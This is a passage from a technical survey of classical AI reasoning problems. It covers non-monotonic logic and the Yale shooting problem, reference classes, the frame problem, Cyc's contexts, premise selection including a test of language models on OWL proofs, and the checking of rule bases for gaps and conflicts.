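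where T(f, s) means that fact f is true in situation s, AB(f, e, s) means that event e is abnormal with respect to f in s, and RESULT(e, s) is the situation after the event. The axioms alone do not even show that the man survives the loading of the gun, because they do not exclude an abnormality there. McCarthy's method, circumscription, adds the assumption that there are as few abnormalities as possible. More precisely, it accepts whatever is true in every minimal model, meaning every way of satisfying the axioms from which we cannot remove an abnormality without adding another.

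We can build the intended model by working forward in time. Nothing requires the loading to be abnormal, so the man is still alive after it, and the gun is loaded. Nothing requires the waiting to be abnormal either, so he stays alive and the gun stays loaded. The shot then kills him by axiom 3, and this is the only abnormality.

We can also work backward from the end, assuming first that the shooting is not abnormal with respect to the man's being alive. By axiom 3, the gun was then not loaded when it was fired. But it was loaded before the wait, so by axiom 4 the waiting was abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. The man survives, and again there is only one abnormality.

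| | Intended outcome | Unintended outcome |
|---|---|---|
| after loading | man alive, gun loaded | man alive, gun loaded |
| after waiting | man alive, gun loaded | man alive, gun not loaded |
| after shooting | man dead | man alive |
| only abnormality | shooting ends the man's life | waiting unloads the gun |

Every model contains at least one abnormality. The gun is loaded before the wait, so if it is still loaded afterwards, the shooting is abnormal, and if it is no longer loaded, the waiting is abnormal. Both outcomes are therefore minimal, and circumscription supports only the conclusions they share, which are that the man is alive until the shot and either alive or dead after it. Hanks and McDermott got the same two outcomes as extensions in Reiter's logic, and again when they used McDermott's non-monotonic logic and a different way of representing time.

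In the Nixon diamond, the person writing the rules can see two defaults with opposite conclusions. The shooting problem has a single default, and two of its applications conflict. If the gun stays loaded, the shooting is abnormal, and if the shooting is normal, the gun did not stay loaded. There is no axiom that waiting can unload a gun, so the person writing the rules has no obvious reason to look for the second outcome.

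Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the model in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Since the shot comes after the wait, this selects the intended outcome. The system needs the order of events and a rule to keep earlier situations normal first. Tın and Akman, in *Situated nonmonotonic temporal reasoning with BABY-SIT*, used Shoham's theory to implement the problem in a programming environment. The preference works less well for explaining the past. If you park a car in the morning and find it gone in the evening, the preference implies that the car disappeared at the last possible moment. Hanks and McDermott also note that if several years pass between the wait and the shot, we might reasonably assume the gun is no longer loaded.

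Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription to remove abnormalities one at a time, in an order the author specifies with a formula. The formula can give priority to removing earlier abnormalities. Hanks and McDermott object that someone has to know the right answer before writing the formula. They see the preference for early normality as the real theory and the logic as only a way to record it.

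Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, argue that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it arose. Their proposal therefore needs a constraint on abnormality other than a preference for late changes. Hanks and McDermott had already received so many replies that Baker and Ginsberg begin by wondering what another one could contribute.

Hanks and McDermott concluded that the logics they examined were inherently incapable of representing this kind of reasoning. Repaired versions of those logics can produce the intended answer, but each adds a principle about time or change that the four axioms do not contain. This supports the narrower claim that minimising abnormality is not enough.

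### The reference class problem

Conflicts of this kind also occur when the rules contain percentages. A reference class is a group whose statistics we use to judge one of its members. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that the same case can belong to several reference classes, and that its probability can change with the class we use.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended basing a probability on the narrowest class with suitable statistics. If 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and jaundice is all we know about Eric, his probability of hepatitis is 80%. If we also have a figure for patients with jaundice and a fever, and Eric has a fever, we should use that figure instead, just as the specificity principle prefers the more specific rule.

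Letting any group count as a class leads to trouble. Bacchus and colleagues consider the group consisting of Eric and all jaundiced patients without hepatitis. Eric belongs to it, it is narrower than the class of jaundiced patients, and almost nobody in it has hepatitis, so the rule would give him a probability of hepatitis near zero. The philosophers Henry Kyburg and John Pollock responded by excluding classes defined with "or". But some useful statistics describe such classes. In the paper's example, the inherited illness Tay-Sachs disease affects 2% of babies in two populations taken together. If we excluded the combined class and had no separate figure for each population, we could not use this information.

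Even with a reasonable list of classes, there may be no narrowest one. Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. In the paper's example, 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease, but there is no figure for people with both risk factors. We can infer almost nothing about that overlap from the two percentages alone. Suppose each group has 10,000 members and 500 people belong to both. Then 1,500 people in the cholesterol group and 900 of the smokers get heart disease, but the number of cases among the 500 people in both groups could be anywhere from 0 to 500.

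Kyburg used additional rules for choosing a class. As Bacchus and colleagues present it, his strength rule allows the figure for a broader class to be used if it is more precise than the figure for the narrower class and does not contradict it. Suppose that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, and all we know about magpies is that between 0% and 99% of them do. The figure for birds is then more useful for judging whether a magpie chirps. Neither this rule nor specificity applies to Fred, and Kyburg's system gives the interval [0, 1], meaning the probability could be anything.

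Bacchus and colleagues think this gives up too easily. A physician still has to decide how to treat Fred, and they argue that conflicting evidence does not remove the need for guidance. Their own method, random worlds, uses no reference classes. It considers every possible world with N individuals, that is, every way of assigning the properties and relations in the vocabulary to them, and treats all these worlds as equally likely. The probability of a statement φ given a knowledge base KB is then

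Pr(φ | KB) = lim (worlds where KB and φ are true) / (worlds where KB is true)

where the limit is for N growing without bound. (The full definition also allows a small tolerance around each percentage.)

For two classes that hardly overlap, with rates α and β, they prove that this gives

αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β))

If 80% of Quakers and 20% of Republicans were pacifists, the probability that Nixon is a pacifist would be 50%. With 80% in both groups, it would be about 94%, because the method treats the groups as separate pieces of evidence that agree. If "normally" means "almost all", so that almost all Quakers and almost no Republicans are pacifists, the probability does not converge to a limit, because it depends on which "almost" is closer to "entirely". If the defaults are equally strong, the answer is 50%. Bacchus and colleagues connect the missing limit with the two extensions in default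 logic and consider it useful because it shows that the missing information is the relative strength of the defaults.

With Fred's rates of 0.15 and 0.09, this formula gives about 0.017, or 1.7%, which is lower than either rate, although both conditions are supposed to increase the risk. The formula treats 50% as neutral, so any rate below 50% counts as evidence against the disease. Suppose instead that 5% of the whole population gets heart disease (an invented figure). Both of Fred's rates are then above average, and if the two factors raise the odds independently, his risk is about 25%. Bacchus and colleagues do not give 1.7% as Fred's risk, and they restrict the theorem to classes with very little overlap. However, they acknowledge that random worlds has a strong bias towards expecting half of all individuals to have any given property.

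The same issue decides one disagreement between random worlds and Kyburg. Suppose 20% of Republicans and 20% of bankers are pacifists, and Morgan is a Republican banker. Kyburg's answer is 20%. Random worlds treats the two figures as separate evidence against Morgan's being a pacifist and gives a lower probability, about 6% by the formula if the groups hardly overlap. Which answer is better depends on the rate of pacifism in the general population, which the knowledge base does not include. Kyburg's figure seems better if that rate is 20%, since neither group is then unusual, but the lower figure is more plausible if it is 50%.

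Bacchus and colleagues list further problems with their own method, including that its results depend on the choice of vocabulary. If the only property in the vocabulary is "white", an object about which we know nothing has a probability of 1/2 of being white. Dividing "not white" into "red" and "blue" lowers the probability to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about the object. Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller, who co-wrote the paper, had already shown that essentially any interesting method that goes beyond deduction has this problem.

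A more practical difficulty with random worlds is learning from samples. If 90% of the birds in a sample fly, we expect about 90% of other birds to fly. But when we write this information down in the obvious way, random worlds treats the sample and the remaining birds as unrelated and gives a bird outside the sample a 1/2 probability of flying. A medical knowledge base that worked like this could not apply a trial's results to the next patient. The method also gives odd answers about causes and time unless the knowledge base represents them suitably, and in general its probabilities are even harder to compute than entailment in first-order logic.

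Some philosophers hope to avoid the reference class problem by interpreting a probability as a degree of belief about one person rather than a frequency in a group. Hájek argues that versions of the problem affect this interpretation too. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) makes a similar objection to Jonathan Fuller's proposal about medical evidence. A physician who calls Fred's risk a degree of belief still has to decide which objective considerations should determine it.

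A study of heavy smokers with high cholesterol would provide the missing figure for Fred, as a survey of Quaker Republicans would for Nixon. But Fred may also have diabetes, or a father who died of a heart attack, and a group of patients who matched him on all such details would soon be too small to give a reliable rate.

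## Finding the facts that matter among many

Most of what a hospital has on file about Fred, such as his insurer and telephone number, is irrelevant to his heart. Because classical logic is monotonic, adding these facts doesn't invalidate any earlier conclusions, but it does slow down inference. An engine that works forward has more facts to combine, and one that works backward has more rules to try for each condition. If an engine has ten seconds to answer, it may no longer finish a proof that used to take nine.

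Entailment does not distinguish useful conclusions from useless ones, so it does not help the engine choose. "The infection is bacterial" entails "the infection is bacterial or Fred owns a boat" and infinitely many statements like it. Even without these, a knowledge base of 1,000 statements has about 500,000 pairs that an engine could try to combine, and one of 10,000 has about 50 million.

Cyc, a common-sense knowledge base that Douglas Lenat's team began writing by hand in 1984, has tens of millions of statements. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) says that a single step of reasoning from them could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, and that a few more steps would produce trillions of trillions, including how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had.

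### The frame problem

Many of the facts an engine has to track are about things that stay the same. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove in logic that someone who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into a conversation. Their first axioms did not establish that the caller would still have a telephone after looking up the number, so they had to add that fact.

Statements of this kind are called frame axioms, and the frame problem is that a system seems to need so many of them. With 100 properties and 50 actions, there are 5,000 pairs of an action and a property. If two actions affect each property on average, the action changes the property in 200 pairs, and the other 4,800 need frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, count about twice as many because each pair needs one axiom for when the property is true and another for when it is false.

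Leaving out the frame axioms creates gaps. Brachman and Levesque (2003) explain that if the effect axioms for an action do not mention a property, we know nothing about that property after the action. Suppose a record shows that Ann has no penicillin allergy, and a nurse then moves her to another ward. Without a frame axiom for moving patients, the engine can no longer prove that she has no allergy, and R1 is blocked as if the field were empty.

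### Reiter's successor state axioms

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, showed how to get the frame axioms from the effects. The situation calculus is a logical notation in which do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Brachman and Levesque illustrate the method with the property of being broken:

1. List everything that changes the property. Dropping a fragile object breaks it, a bomb that explodes next to an object breaks it, and repairing an object makes it whole.
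2. Assume that the list is complete.
3. Combine the list into one statement, the successor state axiom. An object is broken after an action if and only if the action dropped it and it is fragile, or the action exploded a bomb next to it, or it was already broken and the action did not repair it.

For any property F, the axiom has the form

F(do(a, s)) ↔ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

where P(a, s) means that action a makes F true in situation s, and N(a, s) means that it makes F false. An action that does neither leaves F as it was. One of Brachman and Levesque's examples is that electing a new prime minister of Canada does not change an object's colour. Nobody has to write this down any more, because the axiom for colour covers every action and elections are not among those that change it. In the same way, waiting does not appear in the axiom for "loaded", so the gun in the Yale shooting problem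 stays loaded.

In the example with 100 properties, 100 successor state axioms, one for each property, replace the 4,800 frame axioms. The system also needs 50 axioms stating when each action is possible, and a statement for each of the 1,225 pairs of actions that the two are different. A program can generate the statements about pairs. The successor state axioms do not become very long, since each grows only with the number of actions that affect its property.

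Reiter called this "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)" in his paper's subtitle. The method works only if every action has a definite result, which excludes tossing a coin, and no action makes the same property both true and false. Step 2 is also a kind of closed-world assumption about causes. If the axioms omit the fact that an object breaks when something heavy falls on it, the system will conclude that a vase under a fallen bookcase is still whole. With only the effect axioms, it would have answered "unknown".

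Successor state axioms also leave much of the computation to be done. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) distinguishes the representational frame problem, which these axioms solve, from the inferential one, which they do not. To work out all 100 properties after twenty actions, an engine that goes through the actions one at a time has to apply an axiom 2,000 times, even if each action changed only one property.

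Many programs avoid this with what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which updates the facts that an action changes and leaves the rest alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard and updates the cup's location and the cupboard's contents in its database. If there was a spoon in the cup, the database may still list the spoon as being in the cupboard.

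### Dennett's robots and the problem of relevance

The encyclopedia calls the logical frame problem "more-or-less solved". Philosophers also use the name for the wider problem of how a reasoner finds the few things that matter to its task. Daniel Dennett illustrated this problem in 1984 with a story about three robots. Each has to fetch its spare battery from a room where a bomb will soon explode. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon.

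The first robot pulls the wagon out of the room, and the bomb comes with it. The robot had stored the fact that the bomb was on the wagon, but it had not deduced that pulling the wagon would also move the bomb. Its designers then build another robot that deduces the side effects of its planned actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The designers teach the last robot to tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while the robot is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of side effects it has found to be irrelevant.

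A successor state axiom would let the second robot quickly prove whether its action changes the colour of the walls, but would not stop it from considering the question. Backward chaining would stop it, because no rule for getting the battery out has a condition about the colour of the walls. But a backward-chaining robot would check for a bomb only if someone had written that condition into a rule, so it could easily repeat the first robot's mistake.

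Jerry Fodor thought the problem was a fundamental barrier to explaining thought as computation over stored sentences. When scientists test a theory, a fact from any field may turn out to matter, and Fodor argued that the same is true when we work out the consequences of an action. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Hubert Dreyfus objected that specifying which facts are relevant in each context would lead to a regress, because the program would have to recognise the context from its relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on a broader context, and so on without end.

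The main obstacle is recognising which facts are relevant, rather than the size of the knowledge base. The encyclopedia gives the example of a search engine, which takes a fraction of a second to find every web page that mentions both bananas and mandolins. Fodor found it mysterious how a reasoner could realise that bananas and mandolins are relevant to what it is doing.

McDermott replied that people also miss consequences of what they know, as every beginner at chess does, so a robot need not be perfect. Fodor answered that this does not explain how to decide which facts to leave out. The encyclopedia notes that his objection does not affect engineers who only want more useful programs, and this seems right for a system that prescribes antibiotics. Its designers can choose by hand which facts to include for one subject, but they must make that choice, and the system will treat any fact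 they wrongly leave out as missing.

Fodor also questioned the idea that most actions leave most things unchanged. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge off then changes a property of every particle in the universe. Logic can represent this change in one short statement, so Reiter's method can handle it. But the example shows that whether most things stay the same depends on which properties we include in the vocabulary, and choosing them already involves some decisions about relevance.

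### Contexts in Cyc

Cyc limits the facts an inference engine must consider by dividing its knowledge into contexts, or microtheories. Lenat and Marcus put the number of named contexts at about 10,000, including places, periods, activities and the beliefs of particular people. A context inherits what is true in more general ones, so the context for Canadian professional hockey can use statements about Canadian sports, professional sports, hockey, the time since 1900 and the real world. An engine working in that context can ignore statements from all the others.

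Statements within a context can also be shorter because they don't each have to begin with "in the year 2023". Contexts also keep contradictory statements apart. Cyc can name several Jedi in its Star Wars context and answer that there are none in the real world. If both statements were in a single theory, a general theorem prover could derive anything from them. When a new statement seems to contradict an old one, a software tool alerts the author, who can put the two in different contexts, for example if they were true in different years.

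Some of Cyc's rules are about the contexts themselves. If P is true in context C1, and "P implies Q" is true in context C2, the system has to decide in which contexts it may expect Q to be true. Lenat and Marcus count this among the most important things to know about contexts, and it is also where a needed fact can disappear. Here is an invented case:

- C1, dental records: Ann had a rash after taking penicillin.
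- C2, immunology: a rash after taking penicillin indicates a penicillin allergy.
- C3, prescribing: R1 and the other penicillin rules.

A physician asks in C3 whether Ann should get penicillin. The knowledge base as a whole entails that Ann is allergic, but if C3 inherits from neither of the other contexts and no rule carries the allergy over, that fact is missing from C3 and the engine cannot find it. An engine with negation as failure would then recommend penicillin. Letting C3 inherit from every other context would make the allergy available, but then the division would save no time.

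Cyc leaves out some reasoning too. It has more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. One of them stores chains of locations in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of working up from city to state to country and beyond. Cyc used to call a general theorem prover for problems that none of these reasoners could solve. Lenat reports that more than a million consecutive queries to this prover timed out, and that his team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper. He says the only effect was to make Cyc slightly faster, which is believable because the prover was not producing answers. But without it, Cyc cannot reach some conclusions that its knowledge base entails.

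*The Promise and Limitations of AI*, Lenat's slides for a 2019 talk, divides Cyc's working time into 1% for choosing an overall strategy, 9% for choosing tactics and 90% for carrying them out. Dennett's last robot, by contrast, spent all its time choosing. The slides also show how little of the knowledge base matters to any one task. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, built an application for the Cleveland Clinic that selected patients for clinical trials. Of about 24 million statements, one part of a typical case used 1,879 and another used 1,020, which is fewer than one in 10,000 for each part.

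About 95% of the statements used in that case were in Cyc before the project, which added about 120,000 new ones. A filter that kept only the statements written for the clinic would have removed nearly everything the system needed. These are the company's own figures for a case it chose to present, so they are weak evidence of how often Cyc misses something relevant.

Outside opinion of Cyc is less favourable. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes its results as rather unimpressive given the huge resources put into it, and quotes a 2001 description of the project as one of the most controversial in the history of AI. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) says Cyc has had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp, possibly because it is a closed system. These are judgements rather than measurements,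 and outsiders can hardly measure a system they cannot inspect. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough and that its reasoning is often too slow.

### Premise selection and the SInE algorithm

The same problem arises when theorem provers use large libraries of mathematics. Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean, has more than 200,000 theorems, and a typical proof uses only a handful of them. A step called premise selection picks out a small set of statements before the prover starts. Unlike someone who writes a Cyc context, a selection program makes a new choice for each question.

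SInE, which Kryštof Hoder and Andrei Voronkov described in 2011, selects statements by the terms they contain. Starting from the terms in the question, it adds statements that share a term with it, then statements that share a term with those, and so on. If any shared term were enough, a common word such as "patient" would soon bring in most of a medical knowledge base. SInE therefore lets a term select a statement only if it is the rarest term in that statement, or close to the rarest. If occ(s) is the number of statements that contain the term s, then s selects a statement A when

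occ(s) ≤ t × occ(s′) for every term s′ in A

The number t, called the tolerance, is at least 1. At exactly 1, only the rarest term in a statement can select it, and higher values let more common terms select it too. A user can also limit the number of rounds.

Suppose the question is whether Ann should avoid amoxicillin, and the knowledge base includes the four invented statements below. The numbers show how many statements in the whole knowledge base contain each term. Connecting terms such as "kind of" are much more common, so we can ignore them.

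| Statement | Terms and their frequency |
|---|---|
| Amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. | amoxicillin 6, penicillin 40 |
| Anyone allergic to penicillin should avoid every kind of penicillin. | penicillin 40, allergic 60, avoid 80 |
| Ann took part in the Dunmore trial. | Dunmore trial 2, Ann 12 |
| Everyone in the Dunmore trial is allergic to penicillin. | Dunmore trial 2, penicillin 40, allergic 60 |

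The four statements entail that Ann should avoid amoxicillin, and the proof needs all of them. With a tolerance of 1, SInE starts from the terms "Ann", "avoid" and "amoxicillin". In the first round, "amoxicillin" selects the statement that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. In the second round, the new term "penicillin" selects the rule about avoiding penicillin. Only the term "Dunmore trial" can select either of the other two statements, and it appears nowhere else in the knowledge base, so SInE never selects them, however many rounds it runs. The prover receives only two of the four statements and finds no proof, just as it would if nobody had recorded Ann's part in the trial.

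Raising the tolerance to 6 solves this case. "Ann" occurs in 12 statements, six times as many as "Dunmore trial", so it can now select the statement about her. That adds "Dunmore trial", which selects the last statement. However, a tolerance of 6 also lets "avoid" select any statement that contains it and whose rarest term occurs at least 14 times, and most of those will have nothing to do with Ann. Provers such as Vampire can try several settings in turn, from cautious to generous.

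SInE matches terms without using their meaning. If one statement is about "amoxicillin" and another is about "Amoxil", a brand name for the same drug, no shared term links them. The same problem arises when a language model creates different names for one thing.

Because classical logic is monotonic, a bad selection of statements can keep the prover from finding a proof but cannot make it prove something that does not follow from the full set. If the prover finds no proof, the statements left out might still supply one. Negation as failure removes this protection because it treats whatever the system cannot prove as false. If the selection omits a statement needed to prove that Ann is allergic, the system will conclude that she is not.

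Newer selectors learn from existing proofs which statements tend to be useful together. In 2025, Thomas Zhu and colleagues released LeanHammer, which uses a neural network to select theorems from the Lean library and passes them to automatic provers. They reported that it solved 21% more goals with their selector than with existing ones. A trained selector can link statements that share no rare term, but it can still omit a statement the proof needs.

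### How well language models select premises

Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, tested whether a language model can select the relevant facts itself. OWL is a standard language for ontologies, which define the terms of a field and how they relate. Most of the test questions came from Snomed CT, a medical ontology with more than 350,000 axioms. The researchers gave the model a conclusion, such as that one type of disease is a subclass of another, and a shuffled list of axioms. The list mixed a smallest set of axioms sufficient to prove the conclusion with irrelevant ones that a program had picked by comparing their wording with the conclusion's. The model had to name the axioms needed for the proof, simplify them and write out the proof.

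The selection score is the number of axioms in both the model's set and the correct set, divided by the number in at least one of them. If a proof needs eight axioms and the model names seven of them plus an irrelevant one, the score is 7/9, or about 78%. In the easiest version, with as many irrelevant axioms as needed ones, OpenAI's o4-mini scored above 99% on Snomed CT. The open model Qwen2.5-32B scored about 40%, although nearly all its answers had the correct format. Naming every axiom on the list would have scored 50%.

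The researchers then tested o4-mini with a larger number of irrelevant axioms and without worked examples or a list of inference rules. The last two columns below cover only answers in the correct format.

| Irrelevant axioms per needed axiom | Answers in the correct format | Selection score | Fully correct proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 99.5% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 95.5% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 78.3% | 87.7% | 64.3% |
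| 20 | 61.7% | 79.0% | 56.0% |

Yang and colleagues report relative falls of about 47% in the selection score and about 53% in the share of correct proofs, counting answers in the wrong format as failures. On that basis, correct proofs fell from about 74% of all answers to about 35%. Among answers in the correct format, the selection score fell by only about a fifth, so much of the drop came from wrongly formatted answers.

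A limit of 5,000 tokens (pieces of text) may have cut some of those answers short. A separate test used axioms in ordinary English, with one irrelevant axiom for each needed one. Doubling the limit in that test raised the share of correctly formatted answers only from 84.0% to 85.4%, but the test did not include the longer lists, where the limit could matter more.

Even the hardest lists were short compared with a real ontology. If a proof needs ten axioms, a ratio of twenty to one gives the model 210 axioms to choose from, and some other program would first have to find those 210 among the 350,000 in Snomed CT. OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, and none of the other models tested is newer than June 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

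In a separate experiment, researchers removed between one and four of the needed axioms and asked o4-mini whether the rest were enough to prove the conclusion. It did this well, with an F1 score of about 0.93 however many were missing, though the conclusions all depended on long chains of subclasses, in which a missing link may be relatively easy to spot. But when the researchers asked which of the remaining axioms belonged to the proof, the model's selection score fell by up to 38% as they removed more. Somebody trying to work out which axiom to add would need to know which parts of the proof are still there.

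## Checking a rule base for gaps and conflicts

A missing rule, or a conflict like the one between R2 and R3, usually goes unnoticed until a case exposes it. But the fault is already in the rules, so a program can look for it before the system is used for any patient. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described the earliest known program of this kind in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982). It checked the rules of ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental treatments. The researchers considered test cases essential but rarely sufficient, because even hundreds of runs seldom guarantee that a knowledge base is free of faults. Their checker could also run before ONCOCIN's inference engine was working.

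### The ONCOCIN rule checker

Each ONCOCIN rule set one value, such as the dose of a drug, in a stated context, such as one drug within one combination. The system had no certainty factors, and once a rule had set a value, the engine tried no other rule for it. It used default rules, which supplied a usual value, only after all other rules had failed.

The checker works in four steps:

1. Collect all the rules that set the same value in the same context.
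2. List the conditions that appear in any of these rules.
3. Make a table of every combination of values the conditions can take, and enter the rules that would fire for each one.
4. Mark the combinations where something looks wrong.

Besides conflicts and missing rules, the check covers two kinds of repetition. Two rules are redundant if they fire in the same situation with the same result. One rule subsumes another if both have the same result and the second has all the conditions of the first plus others. For example, R2, which prescribes the full dose for a severe infection, would subsume a rule that prescribes the full dose for a severe infection with a fever.

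Suwa and colleagues show the table for the cancer drug cytoxan in a combination called CVP. Seven rules set the dose using three yes-or-no conditions: whether the blood counts are good enough for a full dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation. These conditions give 2³ = 8 combinations. The doses are in milligrams per square metre of body surface.

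| | Good blood counts | First cycle | First since radiation | Rules that fit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | yes | yes | 80, default 76 | 250 |
| C2 | no | yes | yes | 667, 67 | redundancy |
| C3 | yes | yes | no | default 76 | previous dose plus 50 |
| C4 | no | yes | no | none | missing rule |
| C5 | yes | no | yes | 82, default 76 | 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower |
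| C6 | no | no | yes | 600, 69 | conflict |
| C7 | yes | no | no | default 76 | previous dose plus 50 |
| C8 | no | no | no | none | missing rule |

In C6, rule 600 sets the dose at 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower, while rule 69 starts from the same amount and reduces it because of the poor blood counts. If the previous dose was 300 and the counts call for half the usual amount, rule 600 gives 250 and rule 69 gives 125, and the patient gets whichever dose the engine reaches first. The error is probably in rule 600, since it gives the same dose that rule 82 gives to patients with good counts.

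Rules 80 and 76 also give different doses in C1, but they do not conflict, because the engine never reaches the default. The redundancy in C2 does no harm until somebody changes only one of the two rules, although a scoring system like MYCIN would count the same evidence twice. For a gap such as C4, the checker can write the missing rule in English and leave the dose blank for an expert to fill in.

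The checker tests whether a rule fires but not whether its result makes sense. In C3, rule 76 adds 50 to the previous dose, although a patient in the first cycle may not have had one. Defaults can also hide gaps. In a table for another drug, DTIC, one rule cuts the dose to 25% when the white blood cell count is between 1,500 and 2,000, another cuts it to 50% at somewhat higher counts, and the default is 100%. The checker found no problems, but neither rule covers counts below 1,500, so under this table alone the patients with the fewest white cells would get the full dose. Presumably another ONCOCIN rule postpones their treatment, but the checker examines each table separately.

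While the group was building ONCOCIN, the checker found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, most of which arose because a rule had the wrong context and so appeared in the wrong table. Suwa and colleagues report no counts, so the benefit is hard to judge, but they say engineers and physicians found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules.

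The checker reported a gap wherever a combination of conditions had no rule, so some of the gaps were not real. As Suwa and colleagues point out, nobody needs a rule for pregnant men or alcoholic infants. One false report was still useful. When the checker proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, the group realised that several yes-or-no conditions were different values of a single condition, and that the rules should represent them that way.

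### Four kinds of anomaly

In *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) compare this checker with four later ones. CHECK, which engineers at Lockheed described in 1985, compares every pair of rules in three ways: condition with condition, conclusion with conclusion, and the conclusion of one rule with the conditions of the other. The last comparison identifies rules whose conclusions can satisfy the conditions of others, so CHECK can also find circular chains of rules. But it looks for missing values rather than missing combinations of values. For example, if the rules give small items a low cost and large items a high cost, CHECK reports that no rule uses the value "medium".

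Neither program looks for conflicts that take several steps of reasoning to appear. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, define anomalies in a way that covers whole chains of rules. Let R be the set of rules. An environment E is a set of inputs that could occur together, a constraint is a set of statements that cannot all be true, and a goal is a conclusion that the system exists to produce. In simplified form, the definitions are:

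| Anomaly | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | For every E, R has the same conclusions with and without rule r | "severe infection and fever, so full dose" beside R2 |
| Ambivalence | For some E, R ∪ E entails every statement in a constraint | R2 and R3, if "full dose" and "half the dose" form a constraint |
| Circularity | A rule that concludes H can fire from E ∪ {H} but not from E | "if A then B" and "if B then A" |
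| Deficiency | For some E, R ∪ E entails no goal | a bacterial infection with a penicillin allergy, if the goal is to recommend a drug |

They call conflict in this general sense ambivalence. A program can find it only if someone has supplied the constraints, such as the one about the two doses.

DISPLAN, a system that planned care for patients of the British health service, contained two conflicting rules. One set a homeless patient's entry for "going home" to "no". The other set every category of home assessment to "irrelevant" for homeless patients. "Going home" was one of those categories, so it got two values. Somebody reading the two rules would not see the conflict without also checking the list of categories.

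Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, suggests using the same check to compare what different experts have said. An organisation might want to keep any conflicts it finds between them, since they can show how it actually applies its knowledge.

### The cost of each check

The fastest checks test how each rule connects to the rest. For every condition, the program checks whether an input or another rule's conclusion could satisfy it, and for every conclusion, whether anything uses it. If somebody types "profesor" in a conclusion, the program reports it because no other rule contains that word. The running time grows linearly with the number of rules.

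Comparing rules in pairs is quadratic. With n rules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 124,750 for 500 rules.

The work of checking chains of rules grows exponentially with their length. One method finds the smallest sets of inputs from which the rules derive each conclusion. In the penicillin example, {severe infection} is enough for the full dose and {impaired kidneys} is enough for half. The program then combines the two sets and checks whether one patient could have both conditions. Since a patient could, it reports a conflict. If three more rules lead from a cough to a severe infection, the program must also list {cough} as enough for the full dose. Preece and Shinghal put the number of paths at b^d, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average number of rules in a chain. With three conditions per rule, chains of two rules give 9 paths, and chains of ten give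 59,049.

KB-Reducer, a program from AT&T Bell Laboratories that used this method, took ten hours to check 570 rules and generated 35,000 sets of inputs. That was acceptable for a job that could run overnight. In the worst case, the program would need 3ⁿ sets for n yes-or-no inputs, because each input could be true, false or absent from the set. But as its developer argued, people would have to write millions of rules to reach the worst case with even 25 inputs.

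### Searching for missing rules

Looking for missing rules can take far longer than looking for conflicts, because the checker must consider combinations of conditions that no rule mentions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, many of which may be meaningless. ONCOCIN's checker avoided having so many combinations because each of its tables covered one value in one context. This approach does not work for every rule base. Preece and colleagues had two rule bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90% of the rules set the same value and so would have ended up in one table.

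The COVER tool uses two shortcuts to find gaps. It combines only conditions that already appear together in a rule or a chain of rules, and it tries small sets of inputs before large ones. If no rule can lead from a set towards a goal, COVER reports that set and skips every larger set that contains it. For 144 rules with 49 conditions of three values each, it generated about 11,000 sets. A table of every combination would have had 3⁴⁹ rows, or about 2.4 × 10²³.

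The shortcuts make the reports shorter but less exact, as one of Preece and colleagues' examples shows. It has three rules:

- If a person is enrolled and has no bachelor's degree, the person is an undergraduate.
- If a person is not enrolled and has a bachelor's degree, the person is staff.
- If a person has a bachelor's degree and teaches, the person is a professor.

COVER reports two gaps, "not enrolled and no degree" and "does not teach". The first is right, but the second describes four of the eight possible combinations, and two of those do have a rule. For example, somebody who is enrolled, has no degree and does not teach is an undergraduate. The only gap it adds is the enrolled graduate who does not teach, and the user has to work that out from the report. For a real system, though, one vague report may be easier to use than a full table, which would list each missing case with a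 value for all 49 conditions.

The other shortcut can make COVER miss a gap. If no rule or chain of rules connects two conditions, COVER does not test them together, so it cannot report a missing rule that needs both.

### COVER on real systems

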